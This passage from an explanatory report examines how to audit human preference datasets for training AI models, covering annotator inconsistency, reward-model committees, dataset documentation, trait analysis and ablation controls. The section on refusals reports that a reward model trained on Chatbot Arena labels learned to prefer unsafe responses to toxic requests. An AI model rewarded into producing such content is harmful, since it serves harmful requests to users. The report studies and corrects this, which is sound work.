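Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves, because the software matched prompts, while PRISM's annotators were rating responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator had rated two different responses to the same prompt, and those responses may have deserved different ratings.

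A further check in the paper supports this suspicion. In a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same cut-offs, 54.9% are inconsistent. This rate hardly changes when the required similarity between prompts varies from 0.6 to 1. If people were contradicting themselves about similar content, the rate should fall as the content becomes more alike. A nearly constant rate makes more sense if most of the differences come from the responses.

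The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these to be equivalent and expected different ratings for the other four. For example, they expected a request for pupils' personal details to seem more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. Their detailed analysis counts 106 ratings of those four prompt pairs as consistent, because the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The 35.7% figure includes the same 106 as inconsistent. Counting them as consistent would lower it to about 20%.

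The 44 exact repeats in PRISM are better evidence. In each, an annotator rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers with no preference behind them, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four more to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

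The classification depended partly on the subject of the conversation. If the researchers could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content, they treated an inconsistent rating as a non-attitude. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges this way, although a careless click would produce the same inconsistency. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, where Ghafouri and colleagues consider the problem most serious. They selected the cases for being inconsistent and do not report how many exact repeats received matching ratings, so the 44 cases cannot show how often ratings are inconsistent.

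In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the ratings of the three equivalent prompt pairs differed by more than 30 points. The share ranged from 5% for two questions about Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Annotators rated one reactor prompt about 15 points higher than the other on average, so they may have seen a difference the researcher missed.

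### Does filtering out inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They measured inconsistency differently for this result. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, the researchers divided the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme by the variance expected in random groups of that annotator's ratings. They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

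Careful annotators can score worse than careless ones on this measure. Prompts on one theme may differ greatly in how harmful they are, as the two about school records do. An annotator who reads closely and rates some privacy prompts at 10 and others at 90 will have a high ratio on that theme and look inconsistent, while one who gives them all an 80 based on topic alone will have a low ratio and look consistent.

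To test the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio. They repeatedly drew five annotators from each half and from the whole group, and took majority verdicts with a rating of 50 as the cut-off. The more consistent half's verdicts differed from the whole group's on 17 prompts, and the less consistent half's on 11. Seventeen of the benchmark's 150 prompts would be 11%, but they report 18.6% without explaining how they calculated it. They also did not test a randomly chosen half, which would probably also reverse some verdicts on borderline prompts.

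According to the paper's abstract, filtering shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the mean ratings of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels toward permissiveness. But if some of the less consistent annotators sincerely held more permissive views, or distinguished more finely between prompts, removing them would suppress a viewpoint. The researchers did not retrain a reward model on the filtered labels, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

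Their evidence supports the narrower claim that some annotators give very different ratings to identical content, and that nobody knows how often this happens in most datasets. As a remedy, they recommend deliberately repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to identify only the least consistent annotators. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true consistency is 75% could score anywhere from 55% to 95%. The 500 repeats together would measure the project's overall consistency to within about four percentage points.

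### Reward models as a check on human labels

Another way to audit labels is to compare them with an outside standard. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested Anthropic's HH dataset against a committee of eight reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Each model's vote was the response it scored higher.

| Models that agreed with the human label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
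|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues take the first two rows, which together make up over 25% of the dataset, as a sign of serious quality problems. To find the causes, they had three people relabel 40 pairs from each row and explain their choices. Unlike HH's original annotators, these three could also answer that both responses were good or that both were bad.

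Yeh and colleagues looked at cases where no model supported the original label and most of the new annotators also opposed it, and attributed 64% of them to plain mistakes. In one pair that no model supported, the label ranked advice to ask a dog what it wanted for Christmas above a suggestion of a bed and some toys. If 64% of all the labels that no model supported were mistakes, those mistakes would make up about 4.5% of the dataset, far below 25%.

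Mistakes explained only 2% of the cases where the new annotators disagreed with one another. Different thresholds for a good enough response explained 37%, different criteria 29%, and questions of personal taste, such as travel recommendations, 28%. These shares come from a small sample and depend on how the researchers classified each case, but they suggest that disagreement between annotators is a poor way to find mistakes. Most of the mistakes turned up in pairs where the new annotators and the models agreed that the old label was wrong.

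How much evidence eight unanimous models provide depends on how independent their errors are. If each model matched the human label on 70% of pairs independently of the others, all eight would match it on about 6% of pairs and all eight would oppose it on fewer than 1 in 10,000. The actual figures are 37% and 7%. The models therefore agree with each other far more often than independent models would, either because many pairs have an obviously better response or because the models learned the same preferences from similar training data. Their agreement alone can't show which explanation is right, just as a high kappa can't for human annotators.

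The relabelling gives the committee some support, because the new annotators agreed with the original label more often when more of the models did. But a model that compares two scores cannot indicate that both responses are bad, which was a common verdict on the harmless pairs. Yeh and colleagues also acknowledge that the models' scores may differ from true human preferences.

They also used the committee to clean the dataset, reversing the labels that no model supported and removing the harmless pairs that only one to three models supported. A model trained on the original data correctly predicted 72% of the labels in its test set, and one trained on the cleaned data correctly predicted 83% in its own. If they also used the committee to clean the second test set, as the description suggests, the comparison is partly circular, because the committee's votes helped determine which answers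 counted as correct.

A committee of models is therefore more useful for selecting labels to recheck than for overruling annotators. Yeh and colleagues suggest that annotators recheck labels that differ from every model's choice, and that developers assign extra annotators to pairs on which the models disagree with each other.

### Disagreement as information

A label can also be incomplete rather than wrong. Suppose annotators compare two answers to the question of when Malaysia became independent. One gives 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and the other gives 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If annotators must choose one, the label marks the other as worse, even if most of them would accept both. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing one winner in such cases discards valid answers.

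Twenty Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three of them judged three responses to each prompt and could accept as many as they liked. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people, so picking a single winner would have discarded a response that most of them accepted.

This is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted two or more responses on about 80% of prompts. All three people accepted the same two or more responses on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected at random.

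Chua and colleagues also report that single-winner selection made one group of responses appear dominant when another had more support overall. But 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so the rule for breaking ties could explain that result. This problem does not affect their finding that participants accepted several responses 70% of the time when the form allowed it. A forced choice would have recorded a preference for just one.

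A survey cited in the same paper offers better evidence that disagreement can reflect values. In 2024, the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, asked young people about the privileges that Malays and other indigenous groups receive. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment, so two respondents chosen at random would agree about 47% of the time, about as often as if they had answered by tossing a coin. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment, and guessing would not produce opposite majorities in different groups.

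A reward model trained on labels split like these would score the two positions almost equally, as it would if nobody cared about the question. The developer would need to know whether people disagreed or didn't care before choosing to discard the pair, collect more labels or train separate models for different users.

Some disagreement comes from annotators being inconsistent rather than holding different views. One example is the annotator who rated the same greeting at 10 and at 100. In the four language tasks, inconsistency alone could explain most of the disagreement between people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine preference should last over time, survive changes of wording, fit with the person's views on related matters and predict what the person chooses. A method that models each annotator's preferences will also model their random clicks, so this kind of evidence is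 needed before deciding to preserve a disagreement.

### Which labels readers need

Readers cannot separate these causes if they have only one aggregated label per pair. They need every individual label, including those the developer later filtered out, each with an anonymous annotator ID. They also need deliberate repeats with dates, collected in the same form as the original labels, since changing the form may change the answer.

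Other details help identify particular causes of disagreement. If each label records which version of the instructions applied, readers can check whether disagreement shrank when the instructions became clearer. When annotators choose options such as "both bad" or "cannot judge", they show where a forced choice would have been arbitrary. Short written reasons for a sample of disputed pairs help identify slips, and information about annotators' backgrounds can reveal where majorities in different groups disagree with each other.

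Repeated pairs could help readers interpret the kappa of 0.85 in the invented release. If its forced choices were balanced, that kappa means two annotators disagreed on 7.5% of pairs. If annotators also changed their own answers on about 7% of repeated pairs, nearly all the disagreement could be inconsistency, and a majority vote of several annotators would remove much of it. If they changed only 1%, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences in values or in how people read the instructions, and a majority vote would hide those differences.

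Pairs on which annotators agreed need a separate check, because neither repeated labeling nor disagreement between annotators reveals an error they all share. The developer has to release the prompts and responses along with the labels, so that someone with relevant knowledge can judge a random sample of these pairs without seeing the annotators' choices.

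## Describing the corpus: prompts, responses, annotators and instructions

A corpus description covers where the prompts came from, which models wrote the responses, who the annotators were and what instructions they followed. Checking a random sample of pairs shows which of those labels are wrong, but readers also need this information to know what the dataset as a whole is good for.

Two proposals from 2018 shaped how corpora are described. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, by Emily Bender and Batya Friedman, asked developers to describe the language varieties in their texts and the backgrounds of speakers and annotators. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, borrowed the idea of the datasheet that comes with every electronic component and listed questions about a dataset's purpose, composition, collection, cleaning and maintenance. Both proposals predate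 chat assistants trained on human feedback. A description of preference data also has to cover the two responses and the choice between them.

| Part of the description | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompt sources, dates and topics | The prompts differ from what future users will ask |
| Languages | Most of the data is in one or two of the languages listed |
| Models that wrote the responses | The responses were too alike for annotators to express some preferences |
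| Lengths of winning and losing responses | Annotators rewarded length |
| Distribution of labels | Most pairs were near-ties, or annotators avoided part of the scale |
| How often the first response won | Annotators favoured a position, or better models appeared there more often |
| Duplicates, and overlap with benchmarks | Some pairs count several times, or training included the test questions |
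| Annotators' recruitment, expertise and pay | Annotators lacked the knowledge to judge, or earned more by hurrying |
| Annotators' backgrounds | One group's tastes stand in for everyone's |
| Instructions | "Better" had a meaning that readers would not guess |
| Exclusions | The data has nothing on a subject that matters to the user |

### HelpSteer3-Preference as an example

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has one of the fuller published descriptions. Its 40,476 pairs fall into four subsets.

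| | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,638 | 4,918 | 8,857 | 8,063 |
| Source of prompts | WildChat | WildChat | ShareGPT | ShareGPT |
| Company managing the annotators | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI | Translated |
| Average response, in characters | 1,734 | 1,700 | 2,101 | 1,157 |
| Average label (−3 to +3) | 0.030 | 0.023 | −0.128 | 0.042 |
| Most common labels | Near −2 and +2 | Near −2 and +2 | Near −2 and +2 | Near 0 |

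ShareGPT contains about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. WildChat contains a million, the most recent from April 2024. Both come from real users, which is a strength, but the ShareGPT users were writing to a much weaker assistant. Wang and colleagues suspect that these users kept their requests simple, especially in languages other than English.

The 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages are unevenly represented. Python makes up 38.2% of the Code subset, while Bash scripts make up 1.0%, or about 90 pairs. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the Multilingual subset, while Indonesian makes up 2.1%, or about 170 pairs.

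Seventeen models wrote the responses, including a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4, and the two responses in a pair always came from different models. All were popular in August 2024, so the labels record preferences among answers from that year's models. To avoid using ChatGPT's text, Wang and colleagues also replaced the assistant's earlier turns with new ones written by these models, so a user's follow-up may respond to something no longer in the conversation. They read about a hundred such conversations and found the problem rare, though a sample of that size could miss a problem that affects a few per cent of conversations.

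Preferences are nearly balanced between the first and second responses, with all four average labels close to zero. Negative labels favour the first response, and the Code average of −0.128 shows a small but real advantage for it. With 8,857 pairs, chance alone would usually keep that average within 0.04 of zero. Wang and colleagues say it is possible that some models appeared more often in one position or that annotators favoured one position. A table of models by position would show whether the first explanation is right.

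The last row of the table is harder to explain. Annotators in three subsets usually found one response clearly better, while those in the Multilingual subset gave hedged judgments. Scale AI may have trained its annotators to judge more firmly than Translated did, or the multilingual prompts may be easier, so most models answered them about equally well.

The Code subset seems to support the first explanation, because its prompts also came from ShareGPT and its labels still have two peaks. But code may produce clear winners whatever the source of the prompts, since a bug can make a program fail completely. HelpSteer2-Preference supports the second explanation, because its prompts are in English and came from ShareGPT, and its labels also peak near zero. No subset combines Translated's annotators with WildChat prompts, so the published figures are not enough to identify the cause. NVIDIA could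 have found it by having both companies label the same few hundred pairs.

### Who the annotators were and what they were told

More than 6,400 people labelled HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM subset, work experience in software engineering for Code, and fluency in the language for Multilingual. Before calling a dataset human feedback, readers need to know whether people labelled it. GPT-4 provided all the labels in UltraFeedback and Nectar, and Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it.

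The annotators came from "77 countries/regions", according to the paper, but its 77-row table lists the United Kingdom as both GB and UK and Greece as both GR and EL, so the true number is at most 75. The share of annotators from each country matters more than the number of countries. Annotators in the United States made up 57.3% of the General group, 25.3% of the Code group and 5.6% of the Multilingual group. India and Egypt together supplied over a third of the Code annotators.

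The paper is vaguer about pay. It says that Scale AI sets rates by skill, project and local living costs, and that Translated's annotators earn at least their local minimum wage, but it gives no amounts. Readers also need to know whether annotators are paid per pair or by the hour, because a fixed sum per pair gives them a reason to hurry.

The instructions are unusually complete. Annotators rated each response on five scales, including correctness and verbosity, before ranking the two. They could use a search engine but not an AI model. For code, they also had to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed established style. Annotators can therefore prefer one of two equally correct programs for its comments or style, so preferences in this subset don't measure correctness alone. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason a reward model trained only on the Code subset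 did poorly on benchmarks that check only correctness.

The guidelines also required annotators to skip entire classes of prompts, including requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, requests for unsafe content even in a fictional setting, and questions that required knowledge of events after July 2024. A hospital that wanted an assistant for patients would find no examples of the assistant's main use, and a developer could not use the dataset to teach a model when to refuse a dangerous request.

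### How HH differs

For Anthropic's HH dataset, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, because they wanted to test a training method rather than define the words. HelpSteer3-Preference annotators, by contrast, worked through pages of definitions. Two HH annotators may therefore disagree because they interpreted the words differently.

HH also combines two tasks with opposite instructions. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better response at each step. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response. Pooling the raw choices without reversing the second set would teach a model to cause harm. The instructions also shaped the conversations. Bai and colleagues note that the helpful conversations improve as they go on while the red-teaming ones get worse, which is good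 for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

The models changed during collection as well. The first batch of data came from Anthropic's initial models, the second from models whose outputs an early reward model had screened, and the third from assistants that the team retrained on new feedback about once a week. If preferences are stronger in the third batch than in the first, the cause may be a change in the models or in the annotators. Readers can compare the batches only if the corpus description gives each pair's batch and the annotators who worked on it.

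### What the responses allow annotators to prefer

Annotators can only choose between the responses they see. If both always have the same tone, the labels will contain no information about tone.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, to start conversations about values, but generated the responses differently, and this affected how the responses vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, singles out PRISM for its detailed records of participants' backgrounds. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that its responses to a prompt differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. On abortion, for instance, one model gives information and another declines. Community Alignment's developers asked a single model for four answers with diverse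 values. These answers are similar in style but differ in substance, for example in whether they mention social justice or the environment.

A developer would learn more about which values people hold from Community Alignment than from PRISM, even though PRISM includes more models. Movva and colleagues' method compares only the responses, so the developer could run it before paying for labels.

### Automated descriptions

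Reading 40,000 pairs is impractical, so researchers have begun to use AI models to describe what annotators rewarded. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start from a list of traits, such as "is more verbose" or "makes more confident statements". For each pair and trait, an AI model picks the response that shows more of the trait, or answers that neither or both do. The software then compares these picks with the human labels:

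strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait. Suppose one response is noticeably more verbose in 80 of 100 pairs, and people chose it in 48 of those 80. Their choices match the trait 60% of the time, so kappa is 0.2, and strength is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This means the more verbose response won 16 more times than it lost in 100 pairs (48 wins and 32 losses).

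Findeis and colleagues found the same strength for verbosity in 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. Structured formatting scored 0.17 and factual correctness 0.11. In the MultiPref dataset, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Recruiting experts therefore reduced the advantage of long answers but did not remove it.

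These figures are correlations. Longer answers may win because they cover more of the question, and Findeis and colleagues caution that annotators may not have meant to reward a given trait. For a first look, the Feedback Forensics web app also shows simple counts, including how often the first response won and how often the longer one did.

A fixed list of traits can't reveal a preference nobody thought to include. Movva and colleagues instead look for differences that recur in the data:

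1. Software converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's.
2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder re-expresses each difference in terms of 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model tests the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard features that fail.
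4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

They applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the results appear below.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
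| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points | 13% |

The second and third rows conflict, so a developer who trains on both Chatbot Arena and HH gives the model contradictory signals about refusing. The developer could not learn this from either dataset's size or agreement figures.

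When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the last row, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere, including where they are relevant.

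The features explain only part of people's choices. They predicted the labels with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They are also unlikely to capture factual errors. In the bread example, the method could pick out response B's headings but probably not its false explanation.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined what a reward model learned from the data. They used GPT-4 Turbo to check each text in HH's 160,800 pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. They then took two versions of an open reward model, one trained on other datasets and one trained on those datasets plus HH. For each version, they used a regression to estimate what they call the feature imprint, the number of points a feature adds to a text's score when the prompt and the other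 features stay the same.

The imprint for harmlessness was −0.85 without HH and 2.09 with it, while the imprint for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on HH seems to have made the model favor harmlessness more and eloquence less, as HH's developers presumably hoped. These results depend on how accurately GPT-4 Turbo labeled the features.

Even after training on HH, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, although some of it is inevitable when people disagree so often about HH. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong. The pairs that both got wrong would be a sensible place to start looking for mistaken labels.

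### Correcting the labels on refusals

Chatbot Arena visitors' dislike of refusals led to a documented correction. Movva and colleagues read pairs in which the refusal feature was strong and found that one response had typically declined a toxic request, while the other, which visitors overwhelmingly chose, had often produced the unsafe content.

A reward model trained on these labels learned to prefer unsafe answers, picking the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its results on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of error.

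Visitors to the site probably did prefer the response that gave them what they had asked for, so the original labels were not mistakes. They are wrong only for a developer who wants a model to refuse such requests, and reversing them replaces the visitors' judgement with the developer's. A developer who reverses them should document the change and keep the original labels.

The same labels also affect public rankings, because Chatbot Arena ranks models by how often visitors choose them. After a similar correction, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

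### Five public datasets and UltraMix

Problems also arise when developers combine datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared five public preference datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer (the HelpSteer2-Preference version) and Code-Preference-Pairs. According to the paper's abstract, such datasets often lack metadata, reasons for their design and information about quality. The researchers filled some of these gaps by using Llama 3.3 70B to record each prompt's subject, difficulty and quality, and a reward model to score both responses in each pair.

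In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Djuhera and colleagues attribute many of the remaining pairs to arbitrary choices or nearly identical responses, though the reward model must also have been wrong about some of them. They also found that TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so a developer who merged the two would include many pairs twice.

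They used the annotations to build a new mixture, UltraMix. First they kept pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that the reward model also preferred, dropped those with low scores, and removed duplicates. Models trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs did about as well overall as those trained on the much larger TuluDPO, but worse at coding and following instructions. They then added 17,000 mathematics and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 on information-seeking and reasoning. The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Average scores on 14 benchmarks rose from 53.96 with TuluDPO to 56.04 with UltraMix for a Llama model, and from 59.56 to 62.05 for a Qwen model. Six other models also did best with UltraMix.

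Careful selection evidently made up for a smaller dataset. But the team chose the later additions after seeing which benchmark scores were low, and reported the final result on the same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller on new tests.

Overlap with a benchmark could also inflate the scores. The Llama model's largest improvement over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where it scored 63.32 compared with 56.78. UltraMix includes pairs from UltraFeedback, and Wang and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the sources that UltraFeedback and two similar datasets used for prompts. If TruthfulQA questions had reached UltraMix this way, the model would have trained on some of the questions used to test it.

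The other results are a reason for caution about that explanation. Training on UltraFeedback alone raised the same model's TruthfulQA score by only 3.4 points, while Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised it by 9.3, so TruthfulQA scores can evidently improve a lot without any overlap. Settling the question would require searching UltraMix for TruthfulQA questions, including reworded ones, removing any matches and retraining the model.

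Automated descriptions also need checking. Djuhera and colleagues initially put TuluDPO at 38% information-seeking prompts and 17% mathematics, but a later table gives 48.6% and 5.3%. Using a different total can't explain the change, because one share rises and the other falls. The mathematics share matters because the team used the later figures to decide what UltraMix lacked.

### What totals hide, and what annotators may want hidden

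Accurate totals can still give the wrong impression of a dataset. Code makes up 21.9% of HelpSteer3-Preference, and languages other than English make up 19.9%. If the two were unrelated, about 1,760 pairs would contain coding questions in another language. There are none, because the two subsets do not overlap, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A Korean programmer could see both "Korean" and "Python" in the description and still find no Python questions in Korean.

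The same applies to the annotators. In the Multilingual subset, 12.9% of annotators were in mainland China, 6.0% in Taiwan and 2.5% in Hong Kong. The paper does not separate prompts in simplified and traditional Chinese, so readers can't tell which annotators judged which prompts, even though an annotator's location could decide the label on a question about local history or politics.

A table that crosses subject, language and annotators' location would answer such questions, but it could also expose people. Annotators in Tajikistan made up 0.1% of the Multilingual group, which would be about six people even if all 6,400 had worked on that subset. Adding their profession or age might identify someone, and an anonymous ID would then link that person to every judgement they made, including those about religion or politics.

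Removing the IDs has a drawback too. Most annotators in Community Alignment preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues used annotator IDs to estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Without the IDs, that minority's preference would look like noise.

Developers can reduce the risk by merging small groups, for instance into regions or age bands, and by withholding any table cell with fewer than, say, ten people. They can also publish the prompts, responses and IDs openly and share personal details only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone. For many questions, readers do not need the personal details, so developers can publish only how often each large group preferred each kind of response.

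## Ablations: testing what the dataset contributes

Even a complete corpus description doesn't show whether the labels improved the model trained on them. A higher benchmark score is weak evidence that they did, because longer training or more careful tuning could also have raised it.

A model trained on a feedback dataset may perform well because of the model it started from. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench were built on the same base model or trained on very similar data. The model may also score well because the dataset's prompts resemble the benchmark's questions. If a strong model wrote the responses, a weaker one can improve by imitating them, whichever response the annotators chose.

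The choice of training algorithm alone can greatly change how much a dataset appears to contribute. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant with each of two algorithms, using the same prompts and reward model. On Arena Hard, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the assistant scored 55.7 before training, 58.6 after proximal policy optimisation and 85.0 after REINFORCE. The same annotations therefore produced a gain of about 3 points with one algorithm and 29 with the other. Someone who saw only the REINFORCE result might credit the annotators with the full 29 points.

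### Controls and what each isolates

Seven comparisons cover most of the rival explanations for a gain.

| Model to compare with the full one | What the difference in scores measures |
|---|---|
| No dataset: the starting model, untouched | Everything that came with the dataset, including the extra training |
| Shuffled labels: a coin toss picks each winner | The annotators' choices |
| Length-only rule: the longer response always wins | What the choices contain beyond a preference for length |
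| AI labels on the same pairs | The difference between people's choices and an AI model's |
| One subset removed | What that subset adds |
| Filter switched off | What the filter adds |
| Several sizes, such as 10%, 25% and 50% of the pairs | What more data of the same kind adds |

Shuffling the labels keeps the prompts, the responses and the number of pairs, and removes only the link between the responses and the choice. The length-only rule is a harder test. If annotators and the benchmark's judge both prefer long answers, the annotators' labels will easily beat shuffled labels but may not beat labels assigned by word count. The rule requires no human labeling, yet published examples of this test are hard to find.

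Removing a subset also shrinks the dataset. Without its Code subset, HelpSteer3-Preference would lose more than a fifth of its pairs, and a lower score might reflect only the smaller size. The fair comparison is with a copy that has had the same number of pairs removed at random. Filtering needs the same control because it also discards data.

Every condition also needs an equally thorough search for good training settings. Otherwise, the full dataset may produce better results only because the developer chose the settings for it.

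### The invented release with a shuffled-label control

The company in the earlier example advertised a 6-point gain. Suppose its assistant scored 60 before training and 66 afterwards, and that training began by having the assistant imitate the winning responses. The company then repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels, and the assistant scores 64.

With shuffled labels, the assistant imitated a randomly chosen response from each pair. This still raised its score by 4 points, perhaps because a better model wrote both responses. The annotators' choices account for the other 2 points of the gain. Learning from random preferences can also make a model worse. If the control had scored below the baseline of 60, the annotators' choices would have accounted for more than the whole gain.

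Two points may also be luck. Training the same model twice gives different scores, because the order of the examples and other random details vary. Suppose the company ran each condition three times and the scores within a condition had a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then

√(1²/3 + 1²/3) = 0.82

With only six runs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or about 2.3 points, either side of the estimate. The labels' estimated contribution is 2 ± 2.3 points, so the interval includes zero. The gain over the starting model is 6 ± 2.3 points, which is well above zero. The company therefore has good evidence that the release helped, but no firm evidence that its annotators' labels contributed to the gain.

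More runs would narrow the interval. The next table assumes that the difference and the standard deviation stay the same.

| Runs per condition | 95% interval for the labels' contribution |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Each run with shuffled labels should use fresh coin tosses, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky shuffle.

### Flipping some of the labels

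*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports the closest published experiment to a shuffled-label control. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in only a random share of pairs, then trained reward models on the result. They used four datasets and four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models are small and old by current standards.

Flipping 30% of labels does more damage than it may seem. It has the same effect as replacing 60% of them with coin tosses, since half of the tosses would match the original label anyway. Yet the models kept most of their accuracy:

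| Dataset | Share of original accuracy kept with 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 93–95% |
| LMSYS (Chatbot Arena) | 92–95% |
| SafeRLHF | 85–94% |
| Anthropic HH | 79–93% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets fairly robust, but the percentages overstate how well the noisy models do, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model trained on clean HH labels were right 70% of the time, a noisy model that kept 79% of that accuracy would be right 55% of the time and would lose about three-quarters of the advantage over guessing.

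Still, most of the models stayed accurate, and the Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Take a pair in which 90% of annotators would choose response A. After 30% of labels are flipped, A wins 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). A well-trained reward model would still score A higher, but by about 0.7 points instead of 2.2. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it hardly changes. Shen and colleagues saw the lead shrink in the predicted probabilities, which moved towards 0.5 as they added noise.

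Reward model accuracy is therefore an insensitive measure of label quality. A developer could release a dataset with nearly a third of its labels wrong and still report a reward model almost as accurate as one trained on clean labels. The errors tested here were also random, and random errors do less harm than errors that annotators share.

The same experiments tested the effects of dataset size and of similarity between the two responses in a pair. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with each doubling of the training data, by 2.4 to 4.7% for SafeRLHF, the dataset that gained most. On RewardBench, more data often didn't help and sometimes hurt. SafeRLHF gave the best safety results at every size, and 10,000 of its pairs did better than 140,000 from HH. Choosing pairs with dissimilar responses helped the smallest model but made little difference to the larger ones. Shen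 and colleagues suggest that anyone who releases a preference dataset should report how much better the full dataset performs than a random 10–25% of it.

### Ratings, preferences and a filter put to the test

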